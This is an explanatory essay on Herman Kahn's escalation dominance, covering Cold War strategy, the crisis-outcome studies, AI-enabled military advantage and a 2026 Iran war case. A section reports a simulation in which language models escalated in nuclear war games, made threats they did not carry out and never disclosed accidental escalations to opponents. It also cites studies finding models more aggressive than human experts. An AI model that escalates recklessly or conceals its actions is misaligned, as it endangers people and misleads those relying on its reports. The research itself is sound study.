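# Escalation dominance: from Herman Kahn to AI-enabled military advantage

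## What did Herman Kahn mean by escalation dominance?

A state has escalation dominance when it would gain by escalating a conflict and its opponent could not improve its own outcome by escalating further. An opponent who understands this should back down early, since fighting harder only makes things worse. Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned nuclear strategist, introduced the term in the 1960s. Strategists in the United States have argued over the concept ever since, at first with the Soviet Union in mind and later China, Russia and North Korea. It now also appears in arguments about AI, where people fear or hope that one state will gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

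Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, in 1947. He first worked on weapons design, then studied how a nuclear war would unfold. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies and made him notorious because he concluded that a country could fight such a war and win it. A 2023 Prospect article repeats the common belief that he inspired the mad scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*. Escalation dominance comes from a later and calmer book, *On Escalation* (1965), which grew out of lectures he gave after leaving RAND to set up the Hudson Institute.

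### A threat that was hard to believe

In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, said that local defences needed "the further deterrent of massive retaliatory power". He was implying that the United States would answer any Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear one. The policy was cheap, which mattered because the European members of NATO could not afford armies to match the Soviet build-up in Eastern Europe, and President Eisenhower wanted to hold down defence spending.

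Critics attacked it almost at once, as Morgan (2012) recounts in *Dancing with the Bear*. Moscow might well believe that Washington would answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but critics questioned whether it would believe the same about a conventional invasion or a border incident, when the Soviet Union could strike back with nuclear weapons of its own.

The problem was worst with extended deterrence, which means threatening to fight in order to prevent an attack on an ally. A threat that would mean losing New York for the sake of Hamburg is harder to believe than a threat to avenge New York. In passages from 1960 that Wohlstetter (2010) collects in *Herman Kahn*, Kahn argues that allies would find a threat of general war over a minor provocation too dangerous to live with if they believed it, and would feel unprotected if they didn't. He also doubted that a president would carry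 out the threat once his anger had cooled, since "the nation does not destroy itself in cold blood". The West would therefore need forces for limited wars.

Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, was less critical of the old policy. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, a memorandum that shares its title with his 1966 book, Brodie (1965) recalls that in 1954 almost nobody doubted that a deliberate Soviet invasion of Western Europe would bring nuclear retaliation. But he agreed that the time for relying on such threats had passed. There had to be options for conflicts between a small provocation and all-out nuclear war.

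### Forty-four rungs

Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, the steps by which a dispute could grow into all-out war. Ordinary Cold War disagreement lies below the first rung, and "Aftermaths" lies above the last. He sorted the rungs into seven groups, separated by thresholds that both sides recognise. The Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* transcribes the rungs with his descriptions.

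| Group | Rungs | Threshold on the way in | An example from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | None | Rung 3: a solemn declaration, such as a legislative resolution, to show resolve |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | "Don't rock the boat" | Rung 9: a direct military confrontation that tests each side's nerve |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Nuclear war stops being unthinkable | Rung 12: a large conventional war |
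| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Open, deliberate use of nuclear weapons | Rung 21: a local nuclear strike meant mainly to warn or punish |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attack on the enemy's homeland | Rung 26: a nuclear explosion over an empty desert or mountain top |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | The traditional line between peace and war | Rung 34: weeks or months of hunting down submarines and missiles |
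| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Attack on cities | Rung 39: the two sides destroy each other's cities one at a time |

Kahn cared most about the nuclear threshold. He thought that once a war had started, no other line was as clear or as easy to understand. Two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the threshold for every later dispute, and he called it "extremely shortsighted and imprudent" for the United States to cross it for tactical convenience.

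Even this line depends partly on what people agree to count as crossing it. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", sits below it because a nuclear explosion that is accidental, or that one side passes off as accidental, need not count. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study of escalation for the US Air Force, treats all thresholds as existing in the minds of the people involved. It cites NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, where alliance planners chose cruise missiles for one target because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation.

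Kahn called the ladder "a methodological device", a list of the options open to a strategist, and did not offer it as a forecast. He said that none of the many paths up it "are necessarily or inexorably to be followed", and a state could also climb down. He suggested another picture, a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of options. He also devoted a chapter to the ladder's defects.

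Some of the later criticism therefore applies only partly to Kahn. Krepon (2009) objects that Cold War writing on escalation, and American war plans with it, assumed that Soviet commanders would respect the rungs, which turned out to be badly mistaken. This objection applies more to the plans than to Kahn's book, since he warned that Soviet leaders would probably not picture the same ladder and sketched a separate one for them. Morgan complains that a ladder allows for more intense fighting but not for horizontal escalation, the spread of a conflict to new places. Kahn did include this at rung 13, where a state retaliates in a different theatre from the main one. But that is only one of 44 rungs, and Morgan is right that the ladder as a whole depicts escalation as a rise in intensity.

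### Three definitions

Kahn began by observing that in an ordinary crisis, either side could usually win by putting in more effort, provided the other did not match it. Each side holds back mostly because it fears the other's response, and much less because of the downsides of escalating itself. A side has escalation dominance when it has little reason to fear that response.

Kahn formally defines escalation dominance in an appendix of terms on page 290 of *On Escalation*, as a capacity that, "other things being equal", lets a side "enjoy marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". This is much weaker than the term's reputation suggests, because it does not require superiority on every rung. A state could be dominant across conventional war, say on rungs 12 to 14, and far behind on rung 21. The phrase "other things being equal" also sets aside differences in resolve, meaning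 how much loss or risk a side will bear before it concedes, so the condition is not met when one side cares far more about the outcome.

Later writers tend to define the term more strictly than Kahn did. Morgan quotes Kahn's sentence, then explains it as a condition in which the enemy has no way to escalate that would improve its situation, a requirement Kahn's sentence doesn't include. Miles (2018), in *Escalation Dominance in America's Oldest New Nuclear Strategy*, also quotes the sentence, then says that superiority "at some but not all levels is not true dominance", although it could be under Kahn's wording.

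Kahn later adopted a much stricter definition. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable in the 1980s*, published in 1984 after his death, the United States has escalation dominance only if Soviet leaders "always consider conciliation to be preferable" to fighting on or escalating further. This definition drops the earlier reference to a region of the escalation ladder and depends instead on what Soviet leaders would choose. Wohlstetter's extract makes clear that Kahn knew this required far more than "assured destruction", the ability to ruin the Soviet Union in retaliation. Kahn thought the United States had to meet this standard because it had promised to defend Western Europe.

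The RAND study's definition falls between the two. A side has escalation dominance if it can escalate in ways that hurt its opponent, and the opponent either cannot escalate in return or would gain nothing by doing so. RAND distinguishes this from the ideal of being able to win on any rung of the escalation ladder and choose the rung. It adds that threats to escalate are effective only to the extent that the adversary understands the position it is in.

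RAND's definition is the most useful of the three because it replaces a loose claim about superiority with an answerable question, whether the weaker side would prefer any higher rung. The stronger side need not be ahead on every rung, but analysts have to check them all, since a single attractive option for the weaker side can undo the stronger side's dominance.

### How one rung can undo it

Suppose A and B are in a dispute. The invented numbers below show how good or bad each outcome is for each side, with all losses and expenses included.

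| How it ends | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B concedes at the start | A gets its way | −10 |
| The fight stays on rung 1 | −5 | −5 |
| A climbs to rung 2 and B stops there | +2 | −30 |
| B climbs to rung 3, the last | −20 | −100 |

We can solve this by reasoning backwards from the top rung. If the fight has reached rung 2, B gets −30 by staying there and −100 by climbing, so it stays. A can foresee this, so on rung 1 it is choosing between −5 if it stays and +2 if it climbs, and it climbs. B can therefore foresee that a fight on rung 1 would leave it with −30. Conceding would leave it with −10, so B concedes without a fight. A has escalation dominance in RAND's sense, even though rung 3 would be a disaster for A too.

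If B's result on rung 3 were −25 instead of −100, perhaps because B had learned to protect more of its population, B would climb from rung 2, because it prefers −25 to −30. That would leave A with −20, so A would stay on rung 1 and accept −5. B would then expect −5 from fighting, which is better than −10, so it would fight.

A has lost its dominance even though its forces on rungs 1 and 2 are unchanged and B does worse than A on rung 3 (−25 against −20). B compares rung 3 with its own alternatives and has no reason to care which side suffers more there. Under Kahn's 1965 definition, A could still claim a marked advantage in the region around rung 2, but that advantage would not help it.

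The reasoning also assumes that both sides know the numbers. If A wrongly believes that B's result on rung 3 is −25 when it is really −100, A will hold back on rung 1, and B will fight if it knows of A's mistake. The reasoning further assumes that each side escalates only on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling dropped that assumption in his rival theory, which was based on the risk of losing control.

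### From Western Europe to North Korea

NATO's planners faced a version of B's problem. RAND notes that they worried the Soviet Union might be able to fight a European war on a rung that suited it, leaving the alliance to choose between losing and raising the violence. Brodie answered that the higher rungs favoured the United States and that Moscow knew it. "Our increasing superiority as conflict escalates does and should matter," he wrote, because it made the United States more willing to climb than the Soviet Union. He thought the nuclear stalemate applied only to an all-out exchange, so a threat to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield was at least as likely to stop a European war from growing as to spread it.

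That is dominance over part of the ladder, but not the top. Brodie quotes Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, telling Congress in 1963 that the United States could not build a force able to prevent severe Soviet retaliation. Brodie also disagreed with Kahn about the nuclear threshold. He argued that a strategy of using only conventional weapons works only if the enemy believes in it too. Kahn replied, in effect, that the threshold would be very hard to restore once it had been crossed.

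Europeans liked neither position much. Georges Pompidou, the French prime minister, said that battlefield nuclear weapons would scorch Europe and leave the United States untouched. Kevin Tebbit, once the top civil servant at the British defence ministry, told Prospect that he and his Cold War colleagues mocked Kahn's ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon". Britain and France also lacked the weapons to climb it in stages. Tebbit describes an approach of meeting a conventional attack with conventional forces and, if the enemy was about to overrun NATO territory, using a nuclear weapon mainly to signal that worse could follow.

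People often confuse escalation dominance with NATO's strategy of flexible response. According to Miles, a former Pentagon adviser, flexible response makes an adversary doubt that it would win by escalating, while dominance convinces it that it would lose. A state can create that doubt with a range of options, even without clear superiority.

Fitzsimmons, who thinks escalation dominance is a bad guide to policy, writes in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance* (2017) that American ambitions for it peaked late in the Cold War. He quotes the idea's most famous statement, from "Victory Is Possible" (1980) by the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne. They wanted American forces to deny the Soviet Union "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict". This extended dominance from one region of the escalation ladder to all its upper rungs, four years before Kahn published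 his own stricter version. The aim was more modest than the paper's title suggests, since the Soviet Union could fail on every rung without the United States winning on any. Morgan judges that dominance was never achievable in any meaningful way during the Cold War, though both superpowers built weapons in the hope of it.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had something close to escalation dominance. It had overwhelming conventional superiority, which it demonstrated against Iraq in 1991, and no strong nuclear rival. American planners became "accustomed to escalation dominance", a phrase Fitzsimmons borrows from the strategist Elbridge Colby. Morgan writes that Western leaders assumed any future war would stay at whatever level they chose. But from the late 1990s, a growing number of the Pentagon's own war games ended in uncontrolled escalation, in scenarios that pitted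 limited American forces against plainly weaker opponents. Analysts at first blamed overaggressive players. After another such game in 2004, the Air Force asked RAND for the study that became *Dangerous Thresholds*, which concluded that dominance was better treated as an aspiration than as a feasible objective.

A 2003 Air Force doctrine document on strategic attack defined escalation dominance as "the ability to increase the enemy's costs of defiance" while denying the enemy any chance to offset those costs or escalate in return. However, Fitzsimmons finds that the United States never explicitly adopted it as declared national policy.

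The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear strategy, comes closest, though it does not use the term. Miles reads it as setting a policy of flexible response towards Russia and China and one of dominance towards minor nuclear powers, chiefly North Korea. The review says there is "no scenario in which the Kim regime could employ nuclear weapons and ...". That line alone is a threat of punishment, which any state with a secure arsenal can make. The review's commitment to missile defences and strike forces that would keep ahead of North Korea's missiles indefinitely is better evidence for Miles's reading. Miles himself doubted that this dominance could last. If North Korea's arsenal kept growing for another decade or so, he wrote, the United States would have to give up dominance over it or expect China to expand its own nuclear forces in response.

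## Does the stronger side win crises?

In the three-rung example, each side climbs only when it gains by doing so. Thomas Schelling thought that nuclear crises seldom work this way. Like the critics of massive retaliation, he doubted that a leader could credibly threaten to start an all-out nuclear war deliberately. But a leader can credibly raise the risk of such a war slightly, for example by sending warships to stop another navy's, because frightened officers or faulty radar could then set it off. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he compared the two sides to mountaineers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can throw the other off without being pulled over too, but the one who dares to move closer to the edge may frighten the other into giving way.

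Schelling described escalation as a "competition in risk taking", which a side with more resolve can win even with fewer weapons. Kahn used almost the same phrase in *On Escalation*, so he did not think forces alone settle a crisis either. The dispute is over how much superior forces help once both sides can destroy each other.

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear superiority adds very little in a crisis. He counted a country as winning a war if fighting left it better off than making the concessions that would have avoided the war. By this definition, Britain and France won the Second World War despite their losses, because a Nazi victory would have been worse. Jervis thought that no country could win an all-out nuclear war in this sense.

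Jervis found American officials using a different test. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, wanted to stop the Soviet Union from becoming able to do much more damage to cities and industry than it would suffer itself. A secret 1972 White House memorandum called for forces that would bring the United States out of a nuclear war in better shape than the Soviet Union. Jervis called this view "remarkably apolitical" because it compares the damage to each country without considering whether the dispute was worth it. He added that either side in a conventional war can make peace when its losses grow too high, but a nuclear war might destroy both before they had time to bargain.

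### How much risk is worth running

A simple model makes the dispute exact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a side gains v if its opponent backs down and loses D if the crisis ends in disaster, both measured against what it would get by conceding. If the chance of disaster is p, standing firm is worth (1 − p)v − pD on average. That beats conceding as long as

p < v / (v + D)

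| Side | v | D | Highest risk it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side | 10 | 1,000 | about 1% |
| Its rival | 50 | 1,000 | about 4.8% |
| First side, with damage limitation | 10 | 200 | about 4.8% |

If the danger rises slowly, the first side gives way when it reaches about 1%. Its rival, which cares five times as much about the dispute, wins even if the first side has twice as many warheads.

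Superiority does change the result if it reduces D. Strategists call this damage limitation, and a state does it by destroying enemy weapons before launch or shooting them down afterwards. But the first side has to bring its D down to 200 just to match its rival. If losses were proportional to deaths, it would have to cut the number of its people killed in a war from 100 million to 20 million, for example.

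In principle, superior forces could also work by raising the rival's losses. But the rival's D would have to reach 5,000 before its limit fell to 1%, and a country that already expects to lose its cities has little more to lose. Jervis, following Brodie and Schelling, says the important feature of nuclear weapons is "mutual kill", not "overkill".

A side that wrongly believes it has superiority does worse than one that knows it has none. Suppose the first side thinks its defences have cut D to 200 when the true figure is still 1,000. At a 4% risk of disaster, it expects an average gain of 1.6 from standing firm, but actually faces an average loss of about 30. Its rival also accepts a 4% risk, so neither gives way.

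The model leaves out bluffing. Neither side can see the other's v, and both have reason to exaggerate their own.

### Fitzsimmons's five objections

A conflict over Taiwan could produce such a gap in v. Chinese leaders might believe that their regime would fall if they lost, while the United States would be fighting for regional stability and the credibility of its promises. Fitzsimmons raises this as the first of five objections to seeking escalation dominance. A state would need dominant resolve as well as dominant forces, and that is hard to achieve against a nuclear-armed rival that has already staked a great deal.

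Fitzsimmons's second objection is that the gap in conventional forces between the United States and its main rivals has narrowed, and superiority does not deter a rival that doubts it. He also objects that cyber and space weapons have no agreed place on the escalation ladder. He asks whether a Russian cyberattack on the American power grid would escalate a conflict more or less than missile strikes on bases in Europe. Nobody has a settled answer, so a state could cross a threshold without knowing it.

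Fitzsimmons also worries about misperception. Leaders in a crisis work under stress, with little time and poor intelligence, whatever their strategy. But he thinks a strategy of dominance makes the resulting errors worse, because it depends on showing superiority at every stage. The side that believes it is dominant may underestimate its opponent's resolve, and the weaker side may take a bigger gamble if it sees a brief chance to escalate successfully.

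In the model, the first side might believe that its rival's v is 5 when it is 50. It would then expect the rival to back down at a risk of about 0.5%. When the rival didn't, the first side would keep standing firm until the risk reached 1% and then concede, having gained nothing from the extra risk.

The remaining objection is that, in peacetime, a declared policy of dominance could feed fears of American aggression and start unnecessary arms races. It could also strengthen the factions in Beijing and Moscow most hostile to the United States, and divide NATO. Fitzsimmons grants that rivals have many other motives and that official statements have limited influence. However, dropping the word "dominance" would not solve the problem, because rivals respond to forces as well as statements. If the first side builds defences that cut its D to 200, its rival can build more missiles to raise it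 again.

Fitzsimmons still wants the United States to have a wide range of nuclear and non-nuclear options. He thinks it should seek advantages in managing escalation without trying to convince every rival that the rival will always be inferior, though he admits the distinction is subtle.

### The case for superiority

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, accepts much of Schelling's account but reaches a different conclusion. He argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that nuclear superiority increases a state's resolve. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war is willing to run a greater risk of one, so it is more likely to outlast its opponent. In the model's terms, superiority lowers D. If he is right, better forces can make up for lower stakes, which would answer part of Fitzsimmons's first objection.

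Kroenig later expanded the argument into a book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book, the title is a reply to Jervis, who had called that strategy illogical. The book also responds to the objection about provocation, arguing that critics exaggerate the danger that superiority will cause arms races and instability. Its case on misperception is weaker, because a theory in which superiority makes leaders bolder also implies that leaders who overrate their superiority will be too bold.

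Kroenig tested his theory on 52 cases of one nuclear-armed state facing another in a crisis. He compared the sizes of their arsenals and recorded whether the first state achieved its basic goals. States with larger arsenals were more likely to prevail, even after he controlled for conventional strength. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, his chapter returning to the question with 52 pairings, reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely to achieve its goals.

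*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*, reached a different conclusion. They examined more than 200 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that threats work best when the threatening state could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking territory, and using them would have serious consequences for the user.

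Both results could be right, because they concern different questions. Kroenig asks whether a bigger arsenal helps when both sides have nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons at all helps a state extract concessions, and many of their cases involve no nuclear power on either side. They also count a state as successful only if its demands are met, whereas a state in Kroenig's data can succeed by keeping what it already has.

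The Berlin crisis of 1958 and 1959 supports both Kroenig's conclusion and Sechser and Fuhrmann's, because they count outcomes differently. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. Kroenig looks at whether states achieved their goals, so the crisis counts as a success for the United States, which had far more nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann look at whether threats worked, so it counts as a failure for a nuclear-armed state that made a demand.

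A further problem is that crises and threats do not occur at random. If a weak state gives in quietly to a much stronger one, there may be no public threat to record. The recorded threats will then be mostly against stubborn opponents, and superiority will look less useful than it is. But a strong state may also enter only the crises it expects to win, which would make superiority look more useful than it is. Both studies made statistical adjustments for this, but such adjustments cannot supply the missing data on crises that never happened.

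Kroenig's 52 cases also provide less information than 52 independent cases would, because each confrontation appears twice, once from each side, and one side's success is often the other's failure. Many of the confrontations are between the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is hard to separate the effect of American warheads from that of other differences between the two countries. With so few cases, how an analyst codes a single crisis matters. Coding the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an American victory adds evidence that superiority helps, but Jervis thought the crisis looked more like a compromise the more he learned about it.

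Later work has not settled the matter. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev returned to the question the 2013 studies raised. Their title suggests a focus on whether an arsenal can survive an attack rather than on its size. That would fit the model, since an enemy arsenal that survives keeps D high no matter how many weapons the other side has. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tests whether superiority affects who starts crises. Its results, which held across several measures of the nuclear balance, cast doubt on the school that favours superiority.

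*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a reason for the disagreement. It sorts crises by the strength of the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. A crisis resembles Kahn's ladder when the incentive is strong and control is good, and is closer to Schelling's contest in risk when both are weak. If a study pools different kinds of crisis, its results will depend on its choice of cases, methods and coding.

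Kroenig's correlation is evidence that superiority goes with success, but it does not show that superiority works by lowering D. He measured arsenals, and a state with ten times as many warheads as its rival can still be unable to prevent devastating retaliation.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can now have language models play out invented crises, though they cannot rerun a real one like the Cuban missile crisis with different arsenals. The simulation most relevant to Kahn appears in *AI Arms and Influence*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the Keith Payne of "Victory Is Possible") published in February 2026. Three models, all since superseded, led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns.

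He adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. He gave the models descriptions of the options but not the numbers that ranked them. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at once. At nuclear levels, an action had a 5–15% chance of being pushed higher by accident than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew.

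Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. Half of the twelve ended well before their deadlines because one side had built a decisive lead. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
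|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when it had plenty of time, but it escalated sharply when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's misreading is the error Fitzsimmons expects of a side that thinks it is dominant.

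The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. Payne concludes that threats more often brought counter-escalation than compliance, but the other 73% includes cases where the opponent stayed at the same level. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often didn't act on them, so the overall figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to that model. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of moves at the nuclear level, which included warnings as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground.

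Payne says the results support Kahn, because the side more willing to escalate gained leverage as long as escalation stayed under control. But Kahn's 1965 definition sets willingness aside with the words "other things being equal". In one passage Payne quotes, Claude credits its opponent with escalation dominance "because they're willing to accept higher risks than I am", which is Schelling's argument expressed in Kahn's term. In another game Claude attributed its own dominance to a larger arsenal, so the models used the term in both senses.

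Payne's results on capability count against the stronger reading of Kahn. GPT-5.2 had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power in its games without deadlines and lost them all. It won most of its games with deadlines, although Payne says the material balance had not changed.

The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A side could therefore win by launching a full nuclear attack when its opponent did not. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. The scoring left out most of what the earlier model called D. With D close to zero, standing firm is the better choice at almost any level of risk, which would explain why the bolder player tended to win.

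Payne found that models gained credibility by acting rather than by having a strong arsenal, but another of his scoring rules built in part of that finding. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat of strategic nuclear attack earned only as much territory as a lesser nuclear threat.

The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, though he thinks the deadlines explain most of the change.

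The accidents fit Schelling's account better than Kahn's. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times it had chosen a lesser action that an accident escalated. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

Earlier war games are another reason not to treat language models as stand-ins for human leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by the wording of the scenario. A better test of Kahn's idea would count any all-out nuclear war as a heavy loss for both sides and vary the arsenals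 while keeping the scenarios and deadlines the same.

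## Could AI make one side superior on every rung?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead over the whole world in technology and other resources. He thought the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might gain such a lead. Escalation dominance is narrower because it holds between two sides in a conflict, so a state can have it over one rival but not another.

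A state with a decisive strategic advantage would presumably have escalation dominance over every rival. Anyone who expects AI to give one state that advantage therefore has to explain how the state would overcome the hardest opponents, those that can respond with nuclear weapons. AI might help at several points on Kahn's ladder, and the weaker side has possible responses at each.

| Part of the ladder | What AI might add | How the weaker side might reply |
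|---|---|---|
| Crises short of a large war (rungs 1–11) | Deniable cyberattacks; propaganda tailored to individual leaders | AI advisers and cyber defences of its own |
| Conventional war (chiefly rungs 12 and 13) | Faster targeting; autonomous drones; new weapons | Scattered command; attacks in other places |
| Nuclear war (rung 21 upwards) | Better tracking of launchers and submarines; cheaper interceptors; attacks on command networks | Decoys; more warheads; automatic retaliation |

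Automated weapons research could matter most in the long run, since it would improve everything else. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a country that alone has AI able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It could set millions of artificial scientists to perfecting hypersonic missiles and millions more to attacking its enemies' cyber defences, and fly huge fleets of combat drones without pilots. No country can do this yet, but militaries already use AI to speed up targeting.

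### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An operator can pick a target, compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Language models let the operator ask about the data in ordinary English.

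In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq war. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They also hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.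 The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that these included over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence sites.

Iran could not match this firepower. It fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz. The strait carried almost 21 million barrels of oil and petroleum products a day in early 2025, according to Ferragamo's *The Strait of Hormuz*. This was horizontal escalation, which moved the contest from the air war, where Iran was weakest, to a shipping lane where mines and a few missiles could do great economic harm.

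A mid-June ceasefire broke down within weeks. On 12 July the United States launched new strikes after Tehran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed and hit a Cyprus-flagged ship (Raufoglu, *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*). Washington also blockaded Iran's ports, and by mid-August it was saying it could maintain the blockade indefinitely (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*). In September the two sides discussed reopening the strait in exchange for an end to the blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) describes the main obstacle as each side's reluctance to give up its leverage first.

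Iran and the United States had still not agreed by 4 December. CBS News reported in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* that Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while President Trump argued that the blockade was working well enough to make a deal unnecessary. The American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months and destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week. On 3 December, Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* that American forces may have suffered more damage than Washington had disclosed, and that Iran said it was preparing to break the blockade.

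### Who has the upper hand?

Shuker and Milburn (2026) argue in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran turned military weakness into bargaining power. Since 2005 its Revolutionary Guards had planned a "mosaic defense", with command spread widely enough to survive the death of senior leaders. Iran then only had to hold out while the war grew more expensive for everyone else. Their claim that Tehran was "dictating the terms of the peace" was already out of date when the article appeared on 14 July, two days after the new American strikes. But their point about leverage outlasted the ceasefire, since the Strait of Hormuz was still the main bargaining chip in September.

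By the end of August, the analyst Raz Zimmt thought Iran's position was weakening. In *Iran is losing momentum, but the war is far from won* (Zimmt, 2026), he pointed to the partial reopening of the strait, the growing cost of the blockade and the heavy damage to Iranian industry. But he did not conclude that the United States was winning, because it had failed to bring down the regime or dismantle its nuclear programme, and Iran could still attack tankers, lay mines or call on allies in Yemen and Iraq.

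Later figures give some support to both views. Tanker crossings averaged 11 a day in the week to 21 November, compared with 50 before the war, although some ships cross with their tracking signals off. But according to CBS News' *Oil prices inch back up*, oil prices had fallen by about 20% in recent weeks, which suggests that the closure was having less effect.

By RAND's definition, the United States did not have escalation dominance. It was far stronger wherever it fought Iranian forces directly, but Iran found another way to escalate and evidently preferred it to conceding. The blockade may yet leave Iran with a worse settlement than it could have had in February. But dominance is supposed to make the weaker side back down early, and Iran had still not backed down nine months later.

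It is much harder to say what the war shows about AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and nobody can rerun the campaign without it. The pace of strikes also depended on aircraft, munitions, years of intelligence work and Israeli help. By July, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. If so, the United States no longer needed to find targets faster. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

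The Pentagon still has confidence in Maven, which more than 100,000 personnel were using by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A more capable AI might do what Maven could not, such as clearing mines quickly or finding every launcher along the coast. The war is therefore good evidence against equating fast targeting with dominance, but weak evidence about the limits of AI. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the war also provides no evidence about the upper rungs.

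### An advantage on the lower rungs

Goldstein and Salib think a lead in AI would be valuable even if it left every nuclear arsenal intact. Nuclear powers seldom threaten nuclear war over someone else's territory, because the stakes are too low to justify the risk. The United States made no such threat when Russia invaded Ukraine. A country with much better AI could therefore win proxy wars while staying away from its rivals' homelands. This would be escalation dominance in Kahn's 1965 sense, a marked advantage in one region of the ladder.

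But Goldstein and Salib assume that the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win such wars. The Iranian case and the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan are reasons to doubt this.

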